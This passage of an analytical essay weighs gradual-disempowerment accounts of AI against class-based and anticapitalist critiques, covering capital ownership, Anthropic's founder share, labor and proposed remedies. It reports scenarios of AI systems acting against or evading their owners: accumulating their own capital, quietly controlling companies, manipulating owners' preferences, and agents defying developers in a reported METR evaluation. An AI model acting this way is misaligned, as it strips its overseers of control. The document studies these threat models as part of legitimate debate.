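The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks today's owners would lose their position too. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), he responds to the idea that people could live off AI as landlords live off tenants. Before the Industrial Revolution, he notes, a small landowning class held most of the capital in almost every society and controlled its politics. The new industries needed enormous investment, so landowners should have been in an ideal position to profit. But within one or two centuries they had become a minor force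 in the countries that industrialized. Many lost power through violence, but in other countries they lost it peacefully.

According to Millidge, they failed partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed. Factories and railways could earn far more than farmland, and owning farmland did not make someone good at choosing factories to invest in. A landowner could in principle have sold the estate and bought a share of every new business, but this is hard even now. An ordinary index fund holds mostly large, established companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones.

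Landowners also didn't know enough to claim the new wealth as rent. They knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could charge a tenant farmer nearly everything above subsistence. They knew much less about what a cotton mill on the same field might earn, so the mill's owner kept whatever it earned beyond the rent. Millidge expects AI systems to build up wealth of their own in the same way, by keeping gains that human investors fail to foresee.

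Millidge argues that the original owners' share would shrink toward zero even if newcomers took only a small part of the value, such as 1 percent, in each round of growth. That is correct, but it could take a very long time. Suppose an economy doubles in each round, and newcomers take 1 percent of the new wealth that would otherwise have gone to the original owners. After ten rounds the economy is about a thousand times larger, and the original owners still have 95 percent of it. If newcomers take half of that new wealth instead, the original owners are left with about 6 percent. Millidge thinks that incumbents have usually kept less than half of the total value, so his conclusion could still hold, but it depends on newcomers taking a large part of the new wealth.

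It also depends on who the newcomers are. In the Industrial Revolution they were other people. Marx and Engels told much the same story in *The Communist Manifesto*, where factory owners replace the feudal nobility as the ruling class. If the law treats every AI system as somebody's property, the wealth that today's rich fail to capture will go to whoever owns the most successful AI. A new class of owners would then replace the old one, which fits class theory.

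To explain how humanity could be disempowered, Millidge assumes there will be independent AI agents that can accumulate capital for themselves. He sees little direct economic reason to build them, but thinks they may appear anyway through mistakes, through hostile people, or because companies slowly give their systems more freedom.

A commenter on the essay says that if people could reliably build AI that served their interests, they would be like aristocrats in 1750 who had the same share of the industrialists and workers as they had of the capital, all devoted to making them richer. Such aristocrats would have had no trouble with managers who knew more than they did.

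Other commenters object that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Others reply that some ruling families did much worse, including the French royal family and China's Qing dynasty. Millidge accepts that many descendants of aristocrats now live better than their ancestors did. But their wealth matters less than it seems, because the heir to a dukedom can own a great deal of land and still have very little say in how the country is run.

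His last argument doesn't depend on AI owning itself. Shareholders already have limited control over companies, because managers know and care more about the business than shareholders with small stakes in many companies. AI managers would have even more information and work much faster. They could control companies in practice while people still owned every share, which makes this argument harder to answer than the one about leaks.

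### Why some people might stay in charge

The best-developed reply to gradual disempowerment is that most people could lose their influence, but some would keep it. Davidson (2025) argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people will stop earning wages, but a small fraction of them will still own capital, which AI can invest for them. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If the systems earn wages, competition between easily copied workers should push those wages down toward the cost of running the computers.

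This would change the last row of the table considerably. AI systems might have to pay 45 of the 50 they receive to the owners of the computers they run on. Davidson adds that governments could tax AI's earnings at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. A commenter objects that companies also spend most of their revenue on expenses, and some still grow enormous. Davidson concedes that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs.

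Davidson also doubts that the people at the very top would lose control of the state. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and a few dozen people run them. If their AI systems were truthful, these people would hear that they were about to lose power, and there would be few enough of them to make a deal. He guesses that every human losing power even though researchers have solved AI alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

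If Davidson is right, gradual disempowerment is largely a new way for a ruling class to form. Markets would stop paying most people, governments would stop needing them, and those who owned and ran the AI would be left in charge without having to stage a coup. This is close to the aristocracy that Drago and Laine feared, and it supports the view that gradual-disempowerment accounts extend anticapitalist critique.

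Replying in the comments, Kulveit repeats Millidge's point that investing in a changing economy is difficult, and argues that property and taxes both rely on a state that enforces them. When Davidson asks why people would rely on the state more than they do now, a commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf says that a worker whose savings are stolen can live on next month's wages, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

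Kulveit's best example is the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from officials who collected customs in the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in the taxes and could spend the proceeds. It still collects taxes in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in them. Similarly, a firm might earn income in its shareholders' names while they had no control over how it earned or used the money.

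Another commenter answers that English kings did not lose their power so quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. The commenter thinks this looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of control. The king's power also went to other people, as the landowners' power did. These cases show that a title can outlast the power that once came with it, but not that machines would be the ones to take over, because no machine has been able to before.

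Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about whom a government's AI would obey. Kulveit says that if it served the state as an institution, officials would approve decisions they had no real part in. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving from a republic to a dictatorship, and both its institutions and its citizens would resist. Davidson asks why officials would not notice that they were losing control and change the AI's instructions. Kulveit thinks this overestimates them, since the person nominally in charge of a large organization often serves it more than they control it.

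Much of the argument depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit means AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, without handling conflicts badly. Davidson's optimism requires AI that also tells people when they are harming their own long-term interests. A system that raised a company's profits every year, as its owners had asked, might meet Kulveit's definition and still turn the company into something none of the owners wanted.

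AI could also change what its owners want. Kulveit (2026) compares people living with far more capable AI to five-year-olds living with their parents, who can reshape what a child wants by explaining things or offering new experiences. In his reply to Davidson, he says that poorly paid people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous social media accounts can influence what Elon Musk thinks, despite Musk's far greater wealth. Davidson answers that people would still own the AI systems that produced culture. But people also run the accounts in Kulveit's example, and they make money by attracting attention. A company that owned an AI propagandist might want to make money the same way.

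Davidson himself builds a more detailed version of the opposing case. In his scenario, about twenty AI developers and several blocs of countries compete. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, and people adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. Eventually, anyone who wants to keep up has to use AI that gives them a tiny benefit and directs more than 99 percent of the resources to its own purposes. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

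A co-author of the original paper suggests that owners might even accept such an outcome knowingly. They could take a hundred years of wealth and power in return for leaving everything to their AI afterward. Owners who agreed would get ahead, and the rest would have to follow or fall behind. Millidge expects the transition to last many decades or even centuries, so most of today's owners would never experience the worst of it. They could therefore end human control, including their own, by pursuing their interests as a class.

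### Fortunes that never change

Wealth shares might also stop changing, as Laine suggested in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025) explains the argument and responds to it. In this argument, nobody could get ahead by working or starting a business after the "singularity", the point at which AI begins to transform the world faster than people can follow. Everyone would earn the same return on their investments because they would have equally good AI advisers. If all wealth grew a hundredfold, a person with $10,000 would have $1 million and a person with $10 million would have $1 billion, so the second would still be a thousand times richer than the first.

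If equal advice produced equal returns, the present classes would stay in place forever. That would support the extension reading unusually well, but it conflicts with Millidge's argument that newcomers steadily dilute the original owners. Equal advice might not be enough to produce equal returns, however. When Davidson and his critics discussed this in 2025, a commenter pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

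Alexander gives several reasons to doubt that the distribution of wealth would become permanent. AI might kill everyone, or a superintelligence might abolish property. He thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax the richest heavily enough to bring equality eventually, since the economy would no longer depend on the rich and taxing them could not harm it. The timing of investment could also create new divisions. If investments returned a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, far more than anyone born too late to do the same.

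By January 2026, Alexander was treating the fear of a permanent underclass as a distraction. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he describes rule by oligarchs as "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between human extinction and abundance for all. Even then, he says, people would be fine because some of the oligarchs have promised to give money away. The title comes from his joke that the worst-off might own only a moon.

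He supported this with arithmetic in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grew a hundredfold, giving 1 percent of its wealth to people who had saved nothing would be enough to keep them as well off as they are now. If it grew a millionfold, 0.0001 percent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government. He acknowledges that people in the first industries to be automated may fare very badly before the economy grows this much.

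The arithmetic is right, but it concerns only what people could buy. Someone who lives on an oligarch's charity can't make the oligarch continue it next year. Government redistribution is safer as long as voters can enforce it, but it becomes much like charity once they can't. A socialist who objected to unequal power would therefore still object even if the recipients were very rich.

Two other essays question the assumptions behind predictions that fortunes will become fixed. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* (2026) criticizes a scenario in which people can sell their claims on distant galaxies and the rich buy them. It calls the right to sell such claims a design choice rather than a law of nature. *On owning galaxies* calls it unimaginative to expect today's shares and property rights to survive a singularity.

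Kulveit (2026) notes that owning something often amounts to a row in a database that a state or company runs. An AI adviser could make someone a trillionaire on paper, but the money would be worthless if whoever controlled the police stopped respecting the claim. If a president controlled the police, one group of people would be dispossessing another, but if nobody controlled them, the human owners might all lose together.

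### Seven founders with one share

The people who run AI companies have so far shown no sign of willingly giving up control. Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company would have five classes of common stock, only one of which investors could buy. Wise (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO Live* that the seven co-founders belong to a company, Founder LLC, that will hold a single special share carrying 50.1 percent of the vote. Public shareholders will get one vote per ordinary share and will never be able to outvote them. A separate trust elects most of the board, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

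This favors Davidson's view that identifiable people will stay in charge. The arrangement is also common. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap have extra votes too. Few companies can build AI on the largest scale. Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI*, a Marxist essay, says that the corporations behind the huge investment in American data centers could be counted on one hand.

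However, Anthropic's structure fits a simple theory of rule by owners less well. Each founder has only a modest stake. Lichtenberg reports that they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing their joint majority. Their power comes more from the special share than from their wealth. A pension fund could own more of Anthropic than any one founder and still have almost no say. The sale would let ordinary people share in Anthropic's profits, which partly answers the complaint that they can't invest in AI, but it would give them no control over the company.

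Public shareholders in Anthropic will thus already be in much the same position as the passive shareholders in the table, except that humans make the decisions that shareholders cannot overrule. If the founders and other managers gradually left those decisions to AI, the shareholders' legal rights would stay the same, and the change would not have to appear in their annual statements.

Some evidence also suggests that developers cannot rely on their own systems to obey them. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's agents had acted against their developers' intentions during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents had no income or property, and OpenAI still owned them, so control failed without any change in who held the wealth. The incident suggests that developers have yet to achieve the obedient AI in the table. Anthropic's special share shows who expects to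 be in charge of such AI if they do achieve it.

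## The charge that "humans versus machines" hides class conflict

Many socialists find it strange to say that AI threatens humanity, because humanity includes both Anthropic's founders and the illustrators who have lost work to AI image generators. The MIT economist David Autor (2026) endorses this objection in a review of Maximilian Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction* (2025). He summarizes Kasy as arguing that the basic conflicts over AI are "not between humans and machines but among humans with divergent interests". The people who control the data, computers, expertise and energy behind AI decide what it is for, and everyone else has to live with their decisions.

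If Kasy is right, writers on gradual disempowerment not only leave out class but also put the port's owner and the dockers on the same side. Critics on the left accuse them of making present institutions look better than they are, hiding the people who decide and profit, and distracting from what employers already do with AI. These accusations concern the present economy, so they would matter even if the forecasts about AI were correct.

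### Calling the economy "fairly aligned"

Kulveit and colleagues' first claim is that economies, states and cultures are "fairly aligned" with people. A warehouse worker whose scanner counts the seconds between parcels might read this as approval of how the warehouse is run. "Fairly" here means "to a fair degree", not "justly", but the phrase still suggests that things are going reasonably well, which anticapitalists dispute.

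Kulveit and colleagues foresaw this objection. In a footnote, they define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and say they do not intend to argue "whether or not these systems are ethical or just". They say markets have no built-in ethics and still sustain human trafficking. They also point out that ideologies have driven people to commit genocide in societies that depended on people throughout. In their fourth claim, they acknowledge that present systems may "already reward outcomes that are bad for humans", and a socialist could easily give examples.

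Gradual-disempowerment accounts don't say that capitalism is just. But different people want different things, and the accounts' definition of an aligned economy doesn't explain how to add these wants together. Suppose nine households in a town spend $3,000 a month each, and a tenth, which owns the town's only factory, spends $27,000. The owner then cuts the other households' pay by $500 a month each and spends the extra $4,500. Total spending is still $54,000, and all of it still comes from people. The owner's share has risen from 50 to 58 percent, but the definition doesn't settle whether the town's economy has become any less aligned.

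Some of the paper's evidence has the same weakness. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP. This suggests that people's wants drive the economy, but it doesn't show whose wants do, because one class could take a great deal from another without changing the figure.

Gradual-disempowerment accounts do neglect class conflict, but this doesn't refute their warning about AI. Workers who think the economy exploits them still depend on it, so they have reason to care whether AI will stop it from supporting them.

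One can also accept the warning without defending capitalism. Leggett (2021) argued in *Feeding the Beast* that the superintelligence many researchers fear may already exist as corporate capitalism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that a superintelligent machine would protect itself, keep its goals fixed, improve its own thinking and acquire resources. Leggett thinks the corporate market does all of these things. He says that a computer need not contain silicon, and that a market takes supply and demand as inputs and calculates through offers and contracts.

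Leggett explains why this machine pursues only a return on capital. Limited liability lets investors pool their money without risking more than they put in, so most care about little except the return. The law requires managers to put shareholders first, and anyone in the company who pursues something else may lose their job. Companies that most ruthlessly ignore other outcomes then win more capital through competition. The market therefore places no value on human welfare, or even human life, "except where these prove necessary to providing that return to capital".

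That exception closely resembles what Kulveit and colleagues later called implicit alignment, though Leggett presents it as part of an indictment and they present it as a safeguard people would regret losing. Someone who accepts the indictment has especially strong reason to fear AI, because AI could remove the exception and leave the rest of the system in place.

Leggett probably overstates the legal point, since American courts usually give directors wide discretion over what serves a company. He also thinks states do more than markets to protect people, though they do it very imperfectly and companies can buy politicians. But his paper shows that a severe critic of capitalism can hold the premise that gradual-disempowerment accounts depend on.

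Kulveit and colleagues know this, because they quote his view that corporations can be "legally obliged to do harm to human welfare" where regulation is weak and the harm would benefit shareholders. However, the quotation comes in a survey of related work near the end of the paper, and their six claims don't mention corporations. The charge of flattery is therefore wrong about what they assert, though it is partly right about their emphasis.

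### Who decides and who profits

In *‘AI’ and the quest to redefine workers’ autonomy*, published in the Australian magazine *Overland*, Horning (2023) calls the phrase "artificial intelligence" deeply ideological because it encourages people to discuss a technology as though it were powerful in itself. Horning argues that power is really a matter of what one class can do compared with another. On this view, people who ask what AI wants, or whether it will enslave humanity, put off to an imagined future "the relentless malevolence that capital already abundantly manifests".

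The word "incentives" can also hide class conflict. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence through "individuals and institutions following their local incentives". This phrase leaves out who buys the cranes, lays off the dockers and keeps the money that once paid their wages. The paper mentions that AI companies resist regulation to protect their future profits, but it lists this alongside states competing over AI research and people who want to reduce the stigma against romantic relationships with chatbots. Companies with large lobbying budgets hardly belong in the same category as those people, who have much less power to influence regulation.

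Kasy makes a similar complaint about the idea of AI alignment. He says Facebook's algorithms maximize engagement and profit, as the company designed them to. If they also harm teenagers' mental health, the company can treat that as somebody else's problem. Autor adds the example of Elon Musk, who said his chatbot, Grok, had produced Nazi propaganda because it was too compliant with its users. Autor thinks the real conflict in both cases is between the owners' interests and the public's.

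This reply works well against anyone who treats every harm from AI as an engineering mistake, but less well against Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that whole institutions could gradually stop serving people's interests even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Facebook illustrates their fourth claim well. But Kasy would next ask who controls Facebook, while they would ask what would happen to a rival that stopped maximizing engagement.

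Blix and Glimmer (2025) ask in *Why We Fear AI* who belongs to the "we" that AI supposedly threatens. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has called AI an existential risk, but he has also funded AI companies that sell to the military. They argue that his fears must differ from those of a docker or a screenwriter, since he is much more likely to own the technology than to lose a job to it. They quote the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who suspects that most fears about AI are "best understood as fears about capitalism".

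Blix and Glimmer apply this to a well-known thought experiment in which someone tells a superintelligent machine to make paper clips and it turns the whole Earth into them. The endless pursuit of more, whatever the damage, reminds them of a company. They suggest that people imagine future autonomous machines by drawing on the only autonomous technology they have met so far, technology owned as capital. They write that an oil well is able to extract oil when considered as a tool but has to extract it when considered as capital.

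Yet their explanation of why it has to is as impersonal as anything in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Directors and shareholders decide to keep drilling, but a chief executive who makes less profit than expected soon loses the position, and a company that does so falls behind its rivals. The will to profit is, in their words, "simultaneously somebody's and nobody's". They cite the cultural critic Mark Fisher, who thought people find a system with no center almost impossible to imagine and so keep looking for somebody in charge. Mau gives a more rigorous version of the same idea, in which competition has power over owners as well as workers.

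A Marxist therefore can't object to "incentives" simply because the word refers to nobody in particular. Blix and Glimmer add that the same pressure affects people differently according to their class. A chief executive may experience the pursuit of profit as a personal ambition, while many workers experience it as the opposite of freedom. Kulveit and colleagues explain why no firm can easily stop automating, but they pay little attention to who gets rich in the meantime. A reader can add an account of who gets rich without contradicting them. Leaving it out, though, makes everybody seem equally trapped, which suggests that nobody in particular has to give anything up.

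Some Marxists also think that owners are less trapped than this. Villarreal's *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo* (2025), published in *Cosmonaut*, criticizes Blix and Glimmer for treating capitalists as mere agents of capital. When competition among capitalists is weak, he argues, they can decide together whether to invest, and under neoliberalism they have let whole industries decay rather than endanger their own position. He accepts that firms try hard to cut costs wherever production continues. If he is right about weak competition, his point applies to the small number of companies that build the most advanced AI. Their leaders are few enough to coordinate, so incentives excuse their choices less than they excuse those of thousands of coffee roasters.

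Villarreal also doubts that class explains why people fear AI. Blix and Glimmer think that professionals and managers fear being treated like the people below them. Their example is Amazon, which has automated much of the surveillance of its shelf stockers but not yet the stocking, because surveillance was easier to automate. Villarreal replies that isolated teenagers interested in science, rather than ambitious professionals, developed the arguments about runaway AI on internet forums almost 20 years ago, and that *Why We Fear AI* hardly discusses them. He is right that it should, because a billionaire's fear of AI may be both self-serving and correct.

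### Cheaper work or no work

Some socialists think workers have more urgent worries than replacement. According to Jacobin's *The Problem With AI Is About Power, Not Technology* (2024), AI is degrading human labor rather than abolishing it. Employers break skilled jobs into simpler tasks, hide the people who still do them behind a supposedly automatic system, and pay those workers less. On this view, anyone who warns that human labor is about to lose its value is repeating what employers would like workers to believe.

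In January 2026, Jacobin's *The Sorcerer’s Apprentice Problem in the Age of AI* made a similar argument from history. Earlier technological revolutions created new jobs, as their supporters had promised, but the new work was more fragmented and more closely watched. Early machines took skills away from craftspeople and gave their employers more control, even as total employment grew.

Degradation and replacement can be hard to separate in a workplace. Suppose an agency translates 50,000 words a day and pays 12 cents a word. A translator who manages 2,500 words a day earns $300, and the agency needs 20 translators. The agency then has AI produce the first drafts and pays translators 5 cents a word to correct them. Each can correct 5,000 words a day, for $250. The agency now needs only 10 translators, who each earn $50 less a day for less interesting work.

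If the lower cost brings in twice as many orders, all 20 translators will keep their jobs at the lower pay. The same software and management decision can thus degrade the work with or without replacing half the staff, depending on how many more translations people order when the price falls.

The technology journalist Brian Merchant has collected accounts from hundreds of workers affected by AI, and they describe both outcomes. He told Jon Bateman in the interview *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (2026) that many translators now check what a machine has written, and that managers use this as a reason to pay them less. He compares these workers with the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. One of the machines the Luddites hated, the wide frame, produced cloth that less skilled workers could cut and stitch into stockings. These stockings were cheap but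 fell apart sooner than properly knitted ones.

Merchant has also heard from illustrators and copywriters whose clients stopped hiring them, and he says some companies decided early on that they could do without half their concept artists. Work the public never sees, such as pictures for internal presentations, was often hit hardest, because employers will accept something 60 or 70 percent as good. He acknowledges that his sample is partly self-selected, since people who have lost work to AI are more likely to write to him.

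Managers can benefit from AI without using it. Merchant says they have AI "waiting at the gate" whenever workers think of organizing or asking for a raise. Horning likewise compares AI to a reserve army of strikebreakers who will work to a lower standard for less money. This weakens the complaint that replacement is a distraction. The threat frightens workers only if they believe a machine could take their place, so part of the degradation happening now results from workers being easier to replace.

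The strongest evidence for the complaint comes from jobs that nobody expects to disappear soon. Horning draws on *Data Driven*, Karen Levy's study of long-haul truckers in the United States. The federal government required devices that record driving time, to stop truckers from working dangerous hours. Trucking companies then installed monitors that collect much more, and used the data to take decisions away from drivers. Drivers are still in the cab, but increasingly with a system that watches their bodies as well as the road. Employment figures would not change, and neither would labor's share of national income unless wages fell too.

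The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow thinks it is a mistake even to argue about whether AI can do people's jobs. In *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), he says what a machine does matters much less than "who the machine does it for and who the machine does it to". He fears employers will fire people and replace them with systems that can't do what the salesmen promised.

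Doctorow's question is the right one for deciding whether a use of AI is fair. But workers planning a strike also need to know whether the AI can do their jobs. If it can't, their employer will eventually have to hire people again, and those people will have some leverage. If it can, the employer may never need to rehire.

By late 2026 it was much harder to assume that AI would remain bad at difficult work. In July 2025 the best AI score on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was about 5 percent. In September 2026 QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version. These problems have definite answers, though, and success at them doesn't mean success at everything. In October Epoch AI reported that two slightly older models, with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, had failed to invent a training method as good as one that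 people had recently found.

The evidence on jobs is more modest. Call center employment worldwide grew for more than a decade before peaking in December 2023. By October 2026, the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported that it had fallen 5.3 percent from that peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though the timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

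Those workers have experienced both things the left is arguing about, since their occupation was shrinking and they ended up in a worse-paid one. The fall is far from universal. Call centers and similar firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry's association, The Straits Times reported in November 2026. Some companies may still save more by hiring cheaper workers than by buying machines, as Marx would have expected.

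Villarreal suggests another reason the totals have changed slowly. He thinks companies mostly use AI to speed up their existing workers so that they can keep a smaller workforce. He gives software engineering as an example. This harms workers in a different way from the deskilling Blix and Glimmer describe. A programmer who produces twice as much may be more skilled than before and still find it harder to get a job, because the firm needs only half as many programmers.

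*Jacobin* was largely right about what AI had done to most workers by 2026, but that doesn't mean warnings of replacement were a distraction. American dockworkers went on strike in 2024 to demand limits on automation, and Hollywood's writers had already won a rule against replacing them with AI. The danger of future replacement gave both groups a reason to fight over their current contracts.

### A defense of capitalism from the same premise

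Some people who fear gradual disempowerment do think well of the present economy. Drago and Laine say that democracy and "human-oriented capitalism" have created more value for humanity than any other systems in history. They think both systems reward people for raising others up by raising them up too. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts that people may have to serve the market, "but the market serves them back".

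A socialist would reply that some people get much more back from the market than others. A baker whose employer keeps part of the value the baker's work adds might wonder why the exchange is so uneven. Drago and Laine also call it the great blessing of the present age that states need free, educated and prosperous people to compete. But many workers had to strike for their share of that freedom and prosperity, and a history that credits those gains mostly to competition gives the workers too little credit.

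The disagreement extends to what people should hope for. Drago and Laine want a future in which anyone can still create economic value and displace the existing elite. They object to a permanent aristocracy mainly because outsiders could never rise into it or overthrow it. Most socialists object to any aristocracy, even one whose members change often.

*The Intelligence Curse* therefore leaves out the older criticism of capitalism, and a reader who accepts all of it would replace that criticism with a defense of a threatened system. But its prediction about AI doesn't depend on its praise for that system. Leggett, Drago and Laine all believe that powerful institutions look after people mainly when they benefit from doing so. Drago and Laine admire a system that gives selfish organizations reasons to educate and employ people, while Leggett is appalled by one that values people only for the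 return they bring. Both views give a reason to worry about what happens when people stop bringing a return.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, questions whether people should worry so much. In a 2025 online exchange about the paper, he argued that humanity could lose relative power peacefully and that this might even be good. He compared humanity to the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost influence, but many did not become poorer, and most other people gained. AI systems and people might similarly both gain from trade. Barnett also thinks that AI systems may have interests that deserve moral weight, and that the line between biological and silicon minds is too arbitrary to base policy on.

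Another participant asked what people could trade if machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that they could trade property, such as land, businesses and investments, and live much as retired people do now. He said the law would protect them, as it already protects each person from the far greater combined strength of everyone else. His critic asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat, and added that AI systems would eventually own everything if they earned better returns than people.

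The critic's second point resembles Millidge's, but a socialist would object more simply that Barnett's analogy treats all humans as aristocrats, including those who own nothing. Retired people have savings or pensions to live on, usually from decades of work. A docker who loses a job at 30 with no savings has no pension either, and no land to trade with machines. Here the word "humans" does hide a class division, because Barnett's reassurance applies mainly to people who already own something.

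Barnett does raise the question of whether machines' interests count, which class theory has rarely had to consider. If they do, and if people live on the property income that machines produce, the machines might be the closest thing to an exploited class in the future he describes. A socialist could hardly dismiss that possibility just because it suits the owners of AI companies.

### The left's own argument in 2026

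In early 2026, how socialists should think about AI became a public dispute. In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer, Dan Kagan-Kans argued that most left-wing intellectuals had refused to take the technology seriously. He found versions of the claim that a chatbot cannot think, because it only rearranges text or predicts the next word, in *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*.

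He traced this view largely to the linguist Emily Bender, who helped popularize the term "stochastic parrots" for language models. Bender holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn what the language means. Kagan-Kans objected that no improvement in AI could count against such a claim. A true description of how something works may also reveal little about how much it matters. He pointed out that people who doubted climate change used to find it reassuring that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere.

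Kagan-Kans was especially puzzled by what the left said about jobs. He quoted Doctorow's claim that bosses were firing large numbers of productive workers and replacing them with "janky AI". In *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote that AI would not replace people's jobs but would make them much worse. Kagan-Kans called the resulting picture "practically Cubist", since it showed managers filling jobs with something that wasn't real and couldn't do them.

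The joke is a little unfair. Good stocking makers lost their jobs to bad stockings, and a bad chatbot can put someone out of work if customers tolerate it or the manager misjudges it. But Kagan-Kans was right that some writers on the left had relied too much on AI remaining bad. He quoted a fall 2025 prediction in *n+1* that AI's rapid improvement was already slowing and would stall. By the following September, that was plainly wrong. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors had made a similar criticism of minimizers in *Inhuman Power* seven years earlier.

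Merchant answered Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed out that Americans told pollsters they were more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, and that local coalitions were often defeating data center plans. The public had cheered striking actors and writers, and bills to restrain AI had won majority support in several states. Merchant thought left and liberal critics deserved much of the credit, along with AI executives who kept announcing they would automate everyone's job. He suspected that people who called the left ignorant wanted to change the subject.

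The two were partly arguing about different things. Merchant showed that the left had influence over public opinion, and Kagan-Kans showed that many left-wing writers had misjudged the technology. Both could be right, because a campaign against a data center may succeed even if its leaders think chatbots are useless. Catherine Bracy's *The Critics are Right* seems to take this view. It calls Merchant's reply persuasive but still mostly sides with those who thought the left was in danger of losing the political battle over AI.

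People who oppose AI because they think it doesn't work may lose interest in opposing it once it does. Merchant's argument doesn't depend on that belief. He told Bateman that AI can write decent code, and that people should decide what they want machines to do in a human society whether or not the machines can do it.

The journalist Garrison Lovely tries to combine the left's analysis of power with the fear of replacement in *Obsolete* (2026), which he wrote partly for skeptics and "lefties". In an excerpt published with *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, he describes a tiny group of people, backed by the world's richest organizations, who are trying to make humanity obsolete. He calls their effort the Obsoleting Project. He thinks the usual term, artificial general intelligence, makes people wonder about a new kind of mind when they should be thinking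 about a new kind of machine that produces labor itself.

Lovely argues that earlier machines replaced some labor, but owners still needed people for the rest, and people take a long time to raise, educate and train. A machine that produced labor would remove this limit on what capital can do. The winners would be the machine's developers, the owners of capital, employers, and the countries rich enough to take part. He calls the project "an inequality engine" and considers it a bitter irony that its leaders built it by appropriating the work of the people it would make unnecessary.

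Lovely also thinks that AI safety researchers define their problem too narrowly. They ask how to make AI do what people want and, less often, what people should want. He adds that competing companies will make their systems safe only to the extent that it helps them compete, and that governments will use fear of foreign rivals to justify going faster. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he treats competition and state power as part of the problem from the beginning, but he puts much more emphasis on who is paying for the project and who expects to profit.

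Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, a September 2026 review of the book, begins with a software engineer who has come to dread being asked at work, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" It bothers him that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority and that he now feels replaceable, though he doesn't mind that Claude finds a solution within minutes. In the older vocabulary, he feels his marketplace bargaining power weakening while he still has his job.

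Lovely's argument allows for both class conflict and conflict between humans and machines because he names a winner only for the case where the technology works as its developers intend. In that case, the owners gain what everyone else loses, as class theory predicts. If the technology escapes their control, the owners may lose along with the people they meant to replace. A socialist can therefore oppose the owners without assuming they can control what they build.

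The possibility that everyone might lose also helps explain some strange alliances. The review repeats Lovely's observation that Elon Musk and the Service Employees International Union took the same side in an argument about AI, against the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi and the investor Marc Andreessen. A billionaire and a union can agree that AI is dangerous, but they would probably disagree about who should own it.

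## Remedies if the problem is who owns and controls AI

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the American public a 50 percent stake in the country's largest AI companies. The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But public ownership, an old demand of the left, had also found support among people who don't want to end capitalism. President Trump had said earlier that month that "pieces could be given to the American public", and OpenAI had proposed a public fund of its own.

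The fourth test is whether gradual-disempowerment accounts call for the same remedies as anticapitalist critique. On the extension reading, people lose influence because somebody else owns the machines that replace them, so they should be able to keep that influence by bargaining with the owners, taxing them or becoming the owners themselves. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this. They suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue, both to support people and to subsidize human participation in important sectors. But they expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the harder companies will try to get around it.

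### Bargaining while workers can still strike

Unions can act without a new law. The translators in the earlier example lost pay because their agency could classify their work as correction. Hollywood's writers addressed the same problem in their 2023 contract. It lets studios use AI, but if a studio gives a writer a machine-written draft, it must pay the writer as if no draft existed. A studio therefore saves little by having a machine write the first draft, however good the machine is.

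Union contracts can limit automation, but only until they expire. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won such limits in a contract that runs until 2030. They will then have to win those limits again, possibly from employers who need dockworkers less.

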